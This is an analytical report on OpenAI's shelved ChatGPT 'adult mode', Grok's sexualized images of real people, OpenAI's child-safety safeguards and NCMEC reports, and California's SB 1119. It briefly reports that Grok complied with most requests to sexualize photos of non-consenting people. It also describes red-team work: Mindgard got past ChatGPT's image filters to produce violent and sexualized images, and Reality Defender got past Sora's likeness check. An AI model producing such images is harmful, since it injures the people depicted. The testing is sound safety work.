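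OpenAI's announcement of the wider rollout on 20 January repeated the principle of treating adults like adults but did not mention erotica, which OpenAI planned to introduce for everyone the system classed as an adult.

### Objections inside OpenAI in January 2026

Engadget reported that the advisory council had eight members, although OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) now lists six. Its members include specialists in child development, psychology and the effects of technology on mental health. OpenAI had consulted some of them on its parental controls, including which controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. The company said that the council would advise it but that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

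When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January, the members objected unanimously. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead.

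OpenAI was entitled to overrule its advisers, but their unanimous objection matters because some of them had helped with the parental controls that Lehane was citing that month. A perfect age check would have addressed their concern about minors, but they were also worried about lonely or suicidal adults, whom it would not have protected.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's employees had identified similar risks: compulsive use, users moving on to more extreme material, and sexual chats replacing real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent.

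As OpenAI's vice president of product policy, Ryan Beiermeister led the team that writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also doubted that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were strong enough and that the company could keep adult material away from teenagers, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting.

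OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January after a leave of absence. According to the Journal's article, carried by The Currency, the company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company.

Landymore implies that OpenAI dismissed the senior policy executive in retaliation, and points out that she had started a mentoring programme for women at the company. Neither the programme nor the timing, though suspicious, shows why OpenAI dismissed her, and the company has not published any evidence for its accusation against her. Her doubts about the safeguards are relevant whatever the reason, because she thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation were too weak and was dismissed at most a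 few weeks before Lehane called child safety "a major priority".

### OpenAI's planned limits and xAI's rules

At launch, adult mode would have allowed erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. An OpenAI spokeswoman described it as "smut rather than pornography". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, explains the limit as a way to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform, the problem xAI was facing with Grok. The limit became public in March, after the Grok scandal, but it is unclear from the press accounts when OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI had ruled out deepfakes in 2024, so it knew of the danger before the scandal.

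xAI had been selling sexual content in several forms since the summer of 2025. Its "spicy mode" let subscribers make images and 15-second videos with partial nudity, according to MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds*. Musk said Grok should be able to show the naked upper bodies of imaginary adults but not of real people, as RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship* reports. Like Altman, he used R-rated films as his standard.

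| | OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT | Grok in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual text | Allowed for adults | Allowed, including erotic roleplay with companion characters |
| Sexual voice chat | Not at launch | Allowed |
| Sexual images and video | Not at launch | Partial nudity of imaginary adults |
| Real people | No deepfakes | No pornographic likenesses |
| Finding out who is a minor | Age prediction, with proof of age if needed | Self-reported age in the app, no check on the website |

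The companies' written rules on real people were similar. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing children, but had no general ban on sexual content for adults. A picture that put a real woman in a bikini was not clearly pornographic, so the policy did not clearly cover much of what Grok produced around New Year. The company, by then renamed SpaceXSI, closed most of this gap in August 2026. Its new *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) expressly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their images to show them in an intimate or sexual context.

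The difference was much greater for minors. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published three days after Lehane's interview, found that Grok relied only on stated age to identify teenagers. Teenagers who gave their real age in the app got a restricted version with one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi, but in long conversations it began replying in the voices of adult companions and with explicit content. The adult companions sent notifications inviting users back to sexual scenarios, and users could unlock clothing for them by keeping up daily "streaks". Common Sense Media was OpenAI's partner on the ballot measure at the time, so it had some interest in a rival's reputation, but its institute gave ChatGPT the same "Unacceptable" rating for teenagers eight months later.

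xAI left much of the responsibility to parents. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, admitted users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, warned that some features could produce "sexual situations", and urged parents to monitor their teenagers. OpenAI's plan was considerably more cautious than this. But keeping to text would not have prevented emotional dependence, which was the council's main concern about adults, or stopped the model from writing sexual stories about children.

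### The shelving

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time". Tangermann took the Journal's report to mean that adult mode would launch in about a month.

Instead, on 26 March, news outlets covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. Business Today (2026), the magazine that had interviewed Lehane at Davos, also reported that the company had confirmed the pause. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision.

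The press gave several other reasons:

- Some employees doubted that the project, known internally as "Citron mode", fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report.
- Staff worried about exposing minors to sexual content, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) notes.
- Investors thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation too great for a product with a "relatively small upside".
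- Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which engineers found hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes this problem and suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

Commercial priorities probably explain the timing of OpenAI's decision better than a new concern about users' well-being. The company's stated reason is plausible, since the council had raised the same questions about attachment, but the council did so in January and OpenAI kept going for two more months. By late March its business strategy had changed. It was dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products, and it announced the closure of its Sora video app the same week it ended the erotica plan.

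The Grok scandal may have made investors more nervous about sexual AI products. AFP mentions it as background, but none of these accounts reports that OpenAI, its staff or its investors gave it as a reason for ending the plan.

OpenAI had not revived the plan by early September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

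### Adult mode and the Davos message

Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, saw erotica and child safety as incompatible from the start. Her office argued in October that minors easily get around age checks, and that these checks do nothing about chatbots designed to form emotional bonds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of September 2026 support her first point, since ChatGPT left testers who posed as young teenagers on the adult version. Her second point is a good argument for protecting adults too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about children.

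Offering erotica to adults was arguably consistent with protecting children, since nobody accuses a cinema of neglecting children because it shows adult films to adults. Altman had set out more freedom for adults and more protection for teenagers in the same post, a month before he promised erotica, and everything on Lehane's list concerned minors. But the comparison is limited because cinema staff can look at customers and ask for identification, while OpenAI meant to estimate age largely from behaviour. ChatGPT can also remember users and reply to them, unlike a film.

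The plan would have made Lehane's assurances harder to keep, though it didn't contradict them. OpenAI was promising parents that it could separate teenagers from adults, and was about to give adults something much more harmful to teenagers. In its favour, OpenAI twice delayed the launch rather than go ahead with a system it considered unready, and it never released the feature. But it had told its own advisers that it would go ahead despite their objections.

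OpenAI kept age prediction after dropping adult mode in March, and in August it expanded the restrictions for teenagers. This also weakens the suspicion that it built the system mainly to sell erotica. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, criticized the August launch on different grounds, arguing that OpenAI evidently knew how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chose not to do so for adults. Adults don't need Study Hours or a parent's permission, but the rule that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence would make sense at any age, and the council's January warning also concerned adults.

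## OpenAI's own record on sexual images of children and of real people

ChatGPT was open to the same kind of abuse as Grok because it also lets people upload a photograph and ask for changes. But OpenAI had stricter rules, and ChatGPT refused requests of a kind that Grok usually carried out. ChatGPT also doesn't publish the images it makes. OpenAI's record was weaker with Sora, its video app, where strangers made fetish videos of real women.

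### Rules and safeguards

OpenAI knew that photo editing was risky well before the Grok scandal. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, the accompanying safety document listed the ability to alter an uploaded picture among the features that posed new risks (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), posted less than four months before Lehane's interview in Davos, lists the company's rules on minors. The rules prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as grooming and sexual roleplay involving minors. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models must follow the same rules, and apps aimed at minors may not produce even suggestive content.

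For adults, the rules prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The card doesn't define "sexual", so it's unclear whether the ban covers a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini.

Before training a model, OpenAI removes sexual material involving children from the data. When someone asks ChatGPT for an image, software checks the request and any uploaded picture, and another model checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI bans people who upload or request child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects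 such reports and passes them to the police.

Much of the abuse OpenAI describes doesn't involve generating images. Some people upload existing CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. Others try to get it to write sexual stories about children.

OpenAI concedes that its systems "aren't foolproof", and its former policy executive Ryan Beiermeister also had doubts about them. The systems are unusually hard to test because, according to OpenAI, American law forbids creating CSAM even to find out whether a model will produce it. The company therefore can't measure the most serious failure directly. It has supported a New York bill that would give companies legal protection for some of this testing.

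### Reports to NCMEC

American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it. The table compares OpenAI's reports for the first half of each year. The 2024 figures come from TechStory, and the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
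| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose about 79-fold in the first year and by 69 percent in the second. More people may have been using ChatGPT for abuse, but a company also files more reports when it gains users, lets them upload more kinds of file or gets better at detecting abuse.

User growth can't explain most of the first increase. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025. For that to be a 79-fold rise, it would have needed only about 10 million in early 2024, far fewer than it had. The fall from 3.4 pieces of content per report to one suggests that OpenAI changed how it found or filed cases. The second increase is harder to interpret, because a combination of more users, better detection and more abuse could easily have produced it.

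The totals also don't measure the number of different offenders or images, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user and counts the same picture again if it turns up in another account. They don't distinguish images that ChatGPT generated from images that people uploaded.

NCMEC's national figures show that raw counts can mislead. In 2025, it received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and those reports had no usable information about offenders or victims. About 182,000 reports involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse images. In more than 133,000 others, NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn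 attributes some of the confusion to companies ticking the form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons.

OpenAI and xAI can be compared to a limited extent on the quality of their reports. NCMEC named twelve companies that each filed at least 100 reports in 2025, where more than half of those reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. The list included xAI but not OpenAI. NCMEC added that xAI's reports had improved significantly in early 2026.

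### Tests of ChatGPT's image tools

Reuters' test of Grok after X's restrictions in January provides the best direct comparison. The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, said that the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters findings, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82 percent) and 29 of 43 later that month (67 percent). The fall could be due to chance because there were so few requests. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable.

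Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. That is a large difference from Grok, although the article doesn't say how many times the reporters tried each rival. The test was also easier than real abuse would be, because a request that says the person hasn't consented gives a chatbot an obvious reason to refuse. Someone who wanted the picture would probably leave that out. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. ChatGPT's refusals therefore don't show that it would refuse every attempt to undress someone in a photograph.

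A smaller test in June 2026 had a similar result. WIRED found sexualized images and videos of famous women on Grok's website and tried problematic prompts on other companies' products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one request but made an image from another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's newer filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people.

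ChatGPT did much worse that month in a test by Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Its researcher Jim Nightingale got ChatGPT to produce sexualized and extremely violent images, some of which the BBC saw. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reported that one showed a dead young woman covered in blood and another showed a young woman tied up and gagged. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

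Mindgard was looking for a way past the safeguards, so its success doesn't show how often ordinary requests produce such images. The images were also reportedly violent scenes that ChatGPT had generated, which is a different failure from undressing an identifiable woman in a photograph. But OpenAI's checks on finished images should have caught them regardless of how the request was worded.

OpenAI had published its own test of those checks two months earlier, when it launched Images 2.0. It used prompts it had designed to produce prohibited images of all kinds, including violent, hateful and sexual ones. An AI grader then judged the results. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons about a request before it makes the image.

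| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Rule-breaking images that the checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The model made far fewer prohibited images in thinking mode, but the checks missed a larger share of them. In either mode, a user would have received a prohibited image slightly less than 1 percent of the time.

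OpenAI reported results for sexual content separately when it released the next version in September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, prohibited sexual images got through on 0.52 percent of test prompts with one version of the new model and 1.04 percent with the other, compared with 2.07 percent with Images 2.0. OpenAI found that none of the differences was statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with one, two and four images out of 193 prompts.

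These rates are low for prompts intended to defeat the system. They depend on which attacks OpenAI included, and Mindgard's test suggests that the company missed at least one. OpenAI doesn't give a separate rate for undressing real people or for sexual images of minors. Its category for "compromising depictions of real people" also includes religious satire and other unrelated content.

### Real people in Sora

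In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making AI videos and sharing them in a public feed. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. To appear in videos, users instead scanned their faces, passed a check that they were physically present, and chose who else could use their likeness. OpenAI called this feature a "cameo" and promised users control of their likeness "end-to-end", according to TIME (2025). Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, soon found a way past the safeguard.

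The feature could fail people even when it worked as OpenAI intended. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, then found that a stranger had made a video showing her pregnant (Willison, 2025). In *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, a letter to Altman, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen describes a wider problem of fetish videos that used the likenesses of women who had opted in. The group also objects to videos in which adults depicted pre-teen girls, though it doesn't classify them as CSAM.

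Public Citizen, which was campaigning to have Sora withdrawn, doesn't say how many such videos there were. But the women's complaint resembles the one about Grok's bikini pictures. Strangers had made the videos for sexual purposes, and agreeing to appear in other people's videos doesn't mean agreeing to that use. The videos contained no nudity, so a nudity filter would miss them.

OpenAI responded quickly to complaints about videos of famous people. It paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. Days later, OpenAI, the actor Bryan Cranston, his union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on stronger protections. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that Cranston had complained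 about unauthorized videos of himself. These disputes mostly concerned dignity and commercial rights, not sexual images.

By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its limit on photographs. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from these pictures, and even stricter ones if the videos showed children. It also let people block embarrassing uses of their own cameos. The declaration offered little protection, because a person making an abusive video could lie.

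AP (2026) reported that OpenAI announced Sora's closure the day after publishing these rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reports that the app closed on 26 April and that developers' access was due to end on 24 September.

### The Child Safety Blueprint and the November tools

On 8 April 2026, OpenAI published the Child Safety Blueprint, which dealt with the sexual exploitation of children that Lehane's list at Davos had left out. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) lists its three aims:

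- updating laws to cover AI-generated and altered CSAM
- improving companies' reports so that investigators can use them
- building measures to prevent and detect misuse into AI systems

NCMEC, Thorn and an alliance of state attorneys general contributed to OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*. In it, NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, said she was "encouraged" by OpenAI's work but warned that generative AI was making exploitation easier and more widespread. The blueprint's three aims don't cover sexual images of adults, who made up most of the people in Grok's pictures.

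OpenAI followed the Blueprint with practical tools on 16 November, announced in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The main one, free to vetted organizations, was a classifier that looks for CSAM and can indicate whether AI may have made it. In the company's evaluation, it flagged 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would spare reviewers a great deal of work, and it also means the number of flagged images could nearly halve without any fall in abuse.

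Human review is still necessary. At fal, an early tester of the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

ChatGPT will also interrupt people who try to find abusive material, point them to help and suspend their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. This is milder than the immediate ban OpenAI described in 2025 for uploading or requesting CSAM. The two policies may cover different conduct, since a warning could deter someone searching for such material for the first time.

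### Comparison with Grok

| | OpenAI | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on real people | No sexual deepfakes | No "pornographic" likenesses; an express ban on undressing people only from August 2026 |
| Requests that succeeded in Reuters' test | None in ChatGPT | 45 of 55, then 29 of 43 |
| Public by default | No in ChatGPT; in Sora, only if the user chose to share | Yes for replies from Grok's account on X; no on Grok's website |

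The second row covers only adults. No comparable test exists for sexual images of children, and one is unlikely because creating such images is illegal.

No one outside OpenAI knows how many sexualized images of real people ChatGPT has made, either. X published Grok's images, so researchers could estimate that Grok had made millions of sexualized ones. ChatGPT's images stay private unless a user shares them, so an abusive one might come to light only if the victim saw it and could tell that ChatGPT had made it. ChatGPT's refusals in Reuters' test make abuse on Grok's scale unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller problem that few people have noticed.

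## From ballot measure to California law, January to September 2026

The ballot measure that Lehane promoted at Davos never reached California's voters. Child-safety and consumer groups attacked it in February and March, its sponsors turned to the legislature, and the petition failed in August for lack of signatures. On 10 September Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a law on the same subject. It is stricter than the measure on most points, although legislators weakened it three days before the final vote.

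### The letters of February and March

On 4 February, eight organizations wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees about the measure (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). The signers included groups that work on children's welfare, technology policy and consumer law. They called the measure "seemingly well-intended" but argued that it would exempt AI companies from California's existing consumer protections.

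That was too broad. The measure did bar some claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue a business for breaking other laws. But it barred only claims based on its own new duties, so it would not have blocked lawsuits like the Raine family's.

The objections to the limits on lawsuits were stronger. Families could not have sued over the new duties, and the measure provided no punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish deliberate or reckless conduct. Bennett and colleagues also thought it would block class actions under any state law, preventing many people from suing together. One clause of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* preserved claims under other laws for a child acting "in an individual capacity and not as a class representative". This ambiguous wording didn't expressly prohibit class actions, but a company facing one would surely have argued that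 voters meant to exclude them.

Some of the other objections were weak. The signers suggested that an exemption for business software might cover ChatGPT, but it applied only to systems used solely by businesses. They also said companies would have to alert parents only when certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the text required an alert when there was a "material risk" of it. And they thought OpenAI might be exempt from the limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit. But the OpenAI company behind the campaign was a limited liability company whose parent's members included Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign filing, so the limits probably would have applied to it.

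The signers' last objection was that the two-thirds rule would make the measure hard to change. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," John Bennett, one of the signers, told KQED in an article LAist republished. He suspected this was why OpenAI had wanted a ballot measure.

The rule that amendments must further the measure's purposes would probably have been a greater obstacle than the two-thirds vote, since companies could have challenged almost any tougher amendment in court. AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, and the Senate approved SB 1119 with no votes against. The measure's amendment clause was also looser than the default in California's constitution, which normally requires voters' consent to any change in a law they have approved. Legislators can amend an ordinary law without a two-thirds vote and without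 having to further its original purposes.

In March a second coalition wrote to OpenAI itself, asking it to withdraw the initiative fully. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules", the coalition wrote, as quoted by EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that signed the letter. EPIC argued that the measure was designed to protect OpenAI and would set a precedent for companies to write the rules on harms they had caused. It preferred its own model bill on chatbots.

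Some of the anger was about how the measure came about. Bennett complained that James Steyer of Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been working together on legislation. He was also puzzled that Common Sense Media had made its concessions before the legislature had begun. Advocates, he said, usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain down.

### The sponsors' case

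Besides warning about social media, Steyer argued that competing measures would confuse voters. In Common Sense Media's announcement of the measure, he promised to "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". When critics published their February letter, the organization replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. It did not answer the critics' specific points.

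That comparison was defensible in January, because the measure went further than SB 243, which was already law, on age estimation, audits and advertising. But the critics were comparing the measure with AB 1064 and with what the legislature might pass next.

Lehane made OpenAI's case in a March opinion article, *How California can set the standard for teen AI safety*. "AI knows a lot, but parents know best," he wrote. He argued that minors' safety should come before their privacy, that California could build on its existing laws, and that an agreement with New York would create a national standard in practice. He pointed out that New York had already moved to align its law on advanced AI models with California's.

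The article was much closer to the text than what he had said at Davos, where he promised "age verification" and a ban on companion bots for children. He now described "privacy-preserving age estimation" and safeguards against emotional dependency and simulated romance. He did not mention the limits on lawsuits or the two-thirds rule, the two features critics disliked most.

Lehane also called the proposal a "bill" and urged Newsom to support it. By then, its sponsors were trying to get it through the legislature.

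### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure. The campaign ran through a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was its only funder and that several of the groups it had approached did not know this.

According to Mysterium VPN's company blog, which retells the Standard's findings, three OpenAI lawyers set up the committee on 8 January, the day before OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their partnership. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". The coalition launched publicly on 17 March. Its website's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI. That month it asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities that the Standard found vague and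 fairly uncontroversial.

One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". The leader stopped short of accusing the organizers of lying but called their emails "pretty misleading", according to Gizmodo. At least two groups left the coalition. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

Futurism called the coalition a front group, though its funding was not entirely hidden. The committee name in OpenAI's campaign filing of 22 January, three days after Lehane spoke at Davos, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI", and the company had publicly announced its support for the measure. But a small charity shouldn't have to search campaign filings to learn who is asking it to lend its name.

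The priorities were uncontroversial, so the groups had probably not endorsed anything they disagreed with. OpenAI stood to gain their credibility, as it had with Common Sense Media, but this time the coalition didn't tell some of the groups that they were helping OpenAI.

Gizmodo also suggested that Altman might profit from the measure because he heads another company that sells age verification. This argument is weak because the measure only required companies to estimate age, and ChatGPT used a different company, Persona, for users who had to prove theirs.

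### How the measure left the ballot

Lehane and Steyer had said in January that they might withdraw the measure if legislators acted quickly, according to a report carried by MEXC. So the measure was, from the start, partly a way to pressure the legislature.

The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February. Its sponsors had until 10 August to submit the signatures, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). But later in February, Common Sense Media met with opponents, and the sponsors paused the ballot campaign to negotiate with the legislature. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 on 17 February.

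The sponsors seem not to have formally withdrawn the petition. On 21 August, Hackeling (2026) notified county officials in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26219* that it had failed because it had too few signatures. The notice doesn't give the number submitted. The sponsors had stopped pursuing the ballot months earlier, so the failure does not show that voters rejected the measure.

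It is harder to say why they stopped. The critics' opposition clearly mattered, since the pause followed Common Sense Media's meeting with them. But both sponsors had also said they would accept moving the issue to the legislature. In April, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, and its allies opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but called the bill "an important step in the right direction". They argued that the legislature was a better place for the issue than the ballot because everyone could take part.

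### What SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 is called "Adam's Law", evidently after Adam Raine. Padilla wrote it with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, and Buffy Wicks. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which plausibly covers ChatGPT and which OpenAI has treated as covering it. The law does not ban such chatbots for children. Most of its requirements apply to companies that choose to let children use them.

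For age assurance, a company can either establish each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To establish age, it can use signals from the device's operating system or an app store, which another state law requires from January 2027. If these signals don't establish a user's age, the company must rely on an age determination made under California's law on addictive social media feeds.

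The second option would be very unattractive to OpenAI because adults would face the children's limits on time and memory until the company actually knew they were adults. Most large companies will therefore choose the first. That leaves the role of ChatGPT's own age prediction uncertain, since the law doesn't list behavioural estimates as a way to comply. They may still be acceptable under the social media law, which this law incorporates only by reference.

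Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Severe depression can therefore count even without a physical injury, which it could not under the ballot measure.

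**Time limits and memory.** For children, the default settings must do four things, and only a parent can change them:

- end a continuous session after one hour
- cap total use of the company's companion chatbots at two hours a day
- turn off push notifications
- stop the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. This is a significant change for ChatGPT, where time restrictions have depended on parents setting them. It may also give teenagers a new reason to claim to be adults, and ChatGPT's age prediction performed badly on such claims in the September tests.

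The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. A company can turn memory on for them by default if it has effective controls to keep the chatbot from, for example, returning to topics it has identified as risky. For children of any age, the restriction doesn't cover information needed for safety or for the user's preferences.

The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child. This closes the gap the ballot measure had left for affectionate roleplay. The law also covers claims to be conscious or to have a special understanding of the child, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, excessive flattery, and suggestions that the child come back often. On their face, these rules would apply to Grok's companion characters as well as to ChatGPT.

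Another item on the same list requires companies to take reasonable measures against depicting a child or anyone else in obscene or sexual abuse material, "including a sexual deepfake". This is the law's only direct connection with the Grok scandal. Like the rules in the ballot measure, it applies only to what a chatbot does with a child user, so it would not cover an adult's request for such an image.

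**Crises.** If a company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The ballot measure was stronger in one respect, because it made alerts to linked parents the default. The law adds a duty to keep the relevant records for at least three years after the company sends such an alert, or learns that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Those records could be important evidence in a lawsuit like the Raines'.

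**Advertising and data.** Companies may not sell children's personal information or use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertisements. They can still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, general location, device or interest in a product during the current session. OpenAI says it shows no advertisements to users it places in the teen version, so this mainly restricts what it could do later.

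**Audits.** Existing chatbots need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. A riskier new version needs an audit before release. The company must send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The act contains two versions of the audit section, both with this timetable, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

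**Penalties and lawsuits.** Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The ballot measure left unclear whether penalties would be counted per child. Under the law, a company that negligently omitted a safeguard, affecting 100,000 teenagers, could have to pay up to $500 million, five times the maximum for the same failure under the measure.

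A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over breaches of the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful conduct. They can recover actual damages and legal fees. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. Families can't sue over failures in age assurance, risk assessment, advertising or audits. The text doesn't make clear whether a family could sue if a company wrongly classed a fifteen-year-old as an adult and the adult version then harmed the child. A court may have to decide.

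The rules on risk assessments, default settings, harmful conduct and advertising begin on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's protections for users a company knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break, without setting a later date for the deletion. Unless another provision delays it, those protections would end on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements begin. This looks like a drafting oversight. OpenAI has its own reasons to keep its teen protections in the meantime, but less careful companies might drop theirs.

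### The last days before the vote

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 39–0 on 19 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Legislators amended it in the Assembly on 17 August and again on 28 August, three days before the final votes.

Successive summaries in CalMatters' bill tracker indicate that the last round of changes removed companies' general duty to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. It also removed provisions that would have allowed punitive damages and required auditors to send their full reports to the attorney general. Without the general duty, a family or prosecutor must show under the enacted law that a company broke a specific rule.

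This matters less than it might seem for a family like the Raines, because the law expressly leaves other legal duties in place. They could still argue under ordinary product-liability law that a chatbot was dangerously designed, but they could not use SB 1119 itself to make that argument or to seek punitive damages.

Politico reported that Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the bill. OpenAI would not comment on the record, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. That denial does not rule out an attempted call or contact through staff. However, nobody has shown that Altman obtained any of the amendments, and OpenAI told Politico that Newsom had heard from many interested parties.

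OpenAI's letter of support is dated 28 August, the same day as the last amendments. In it, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill and listed the requirements it favoured, including age determination, audits and parental controls. The timing suggests that OpenAI was supporting the weakened version and may have been waiting for it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had asked for the changes.

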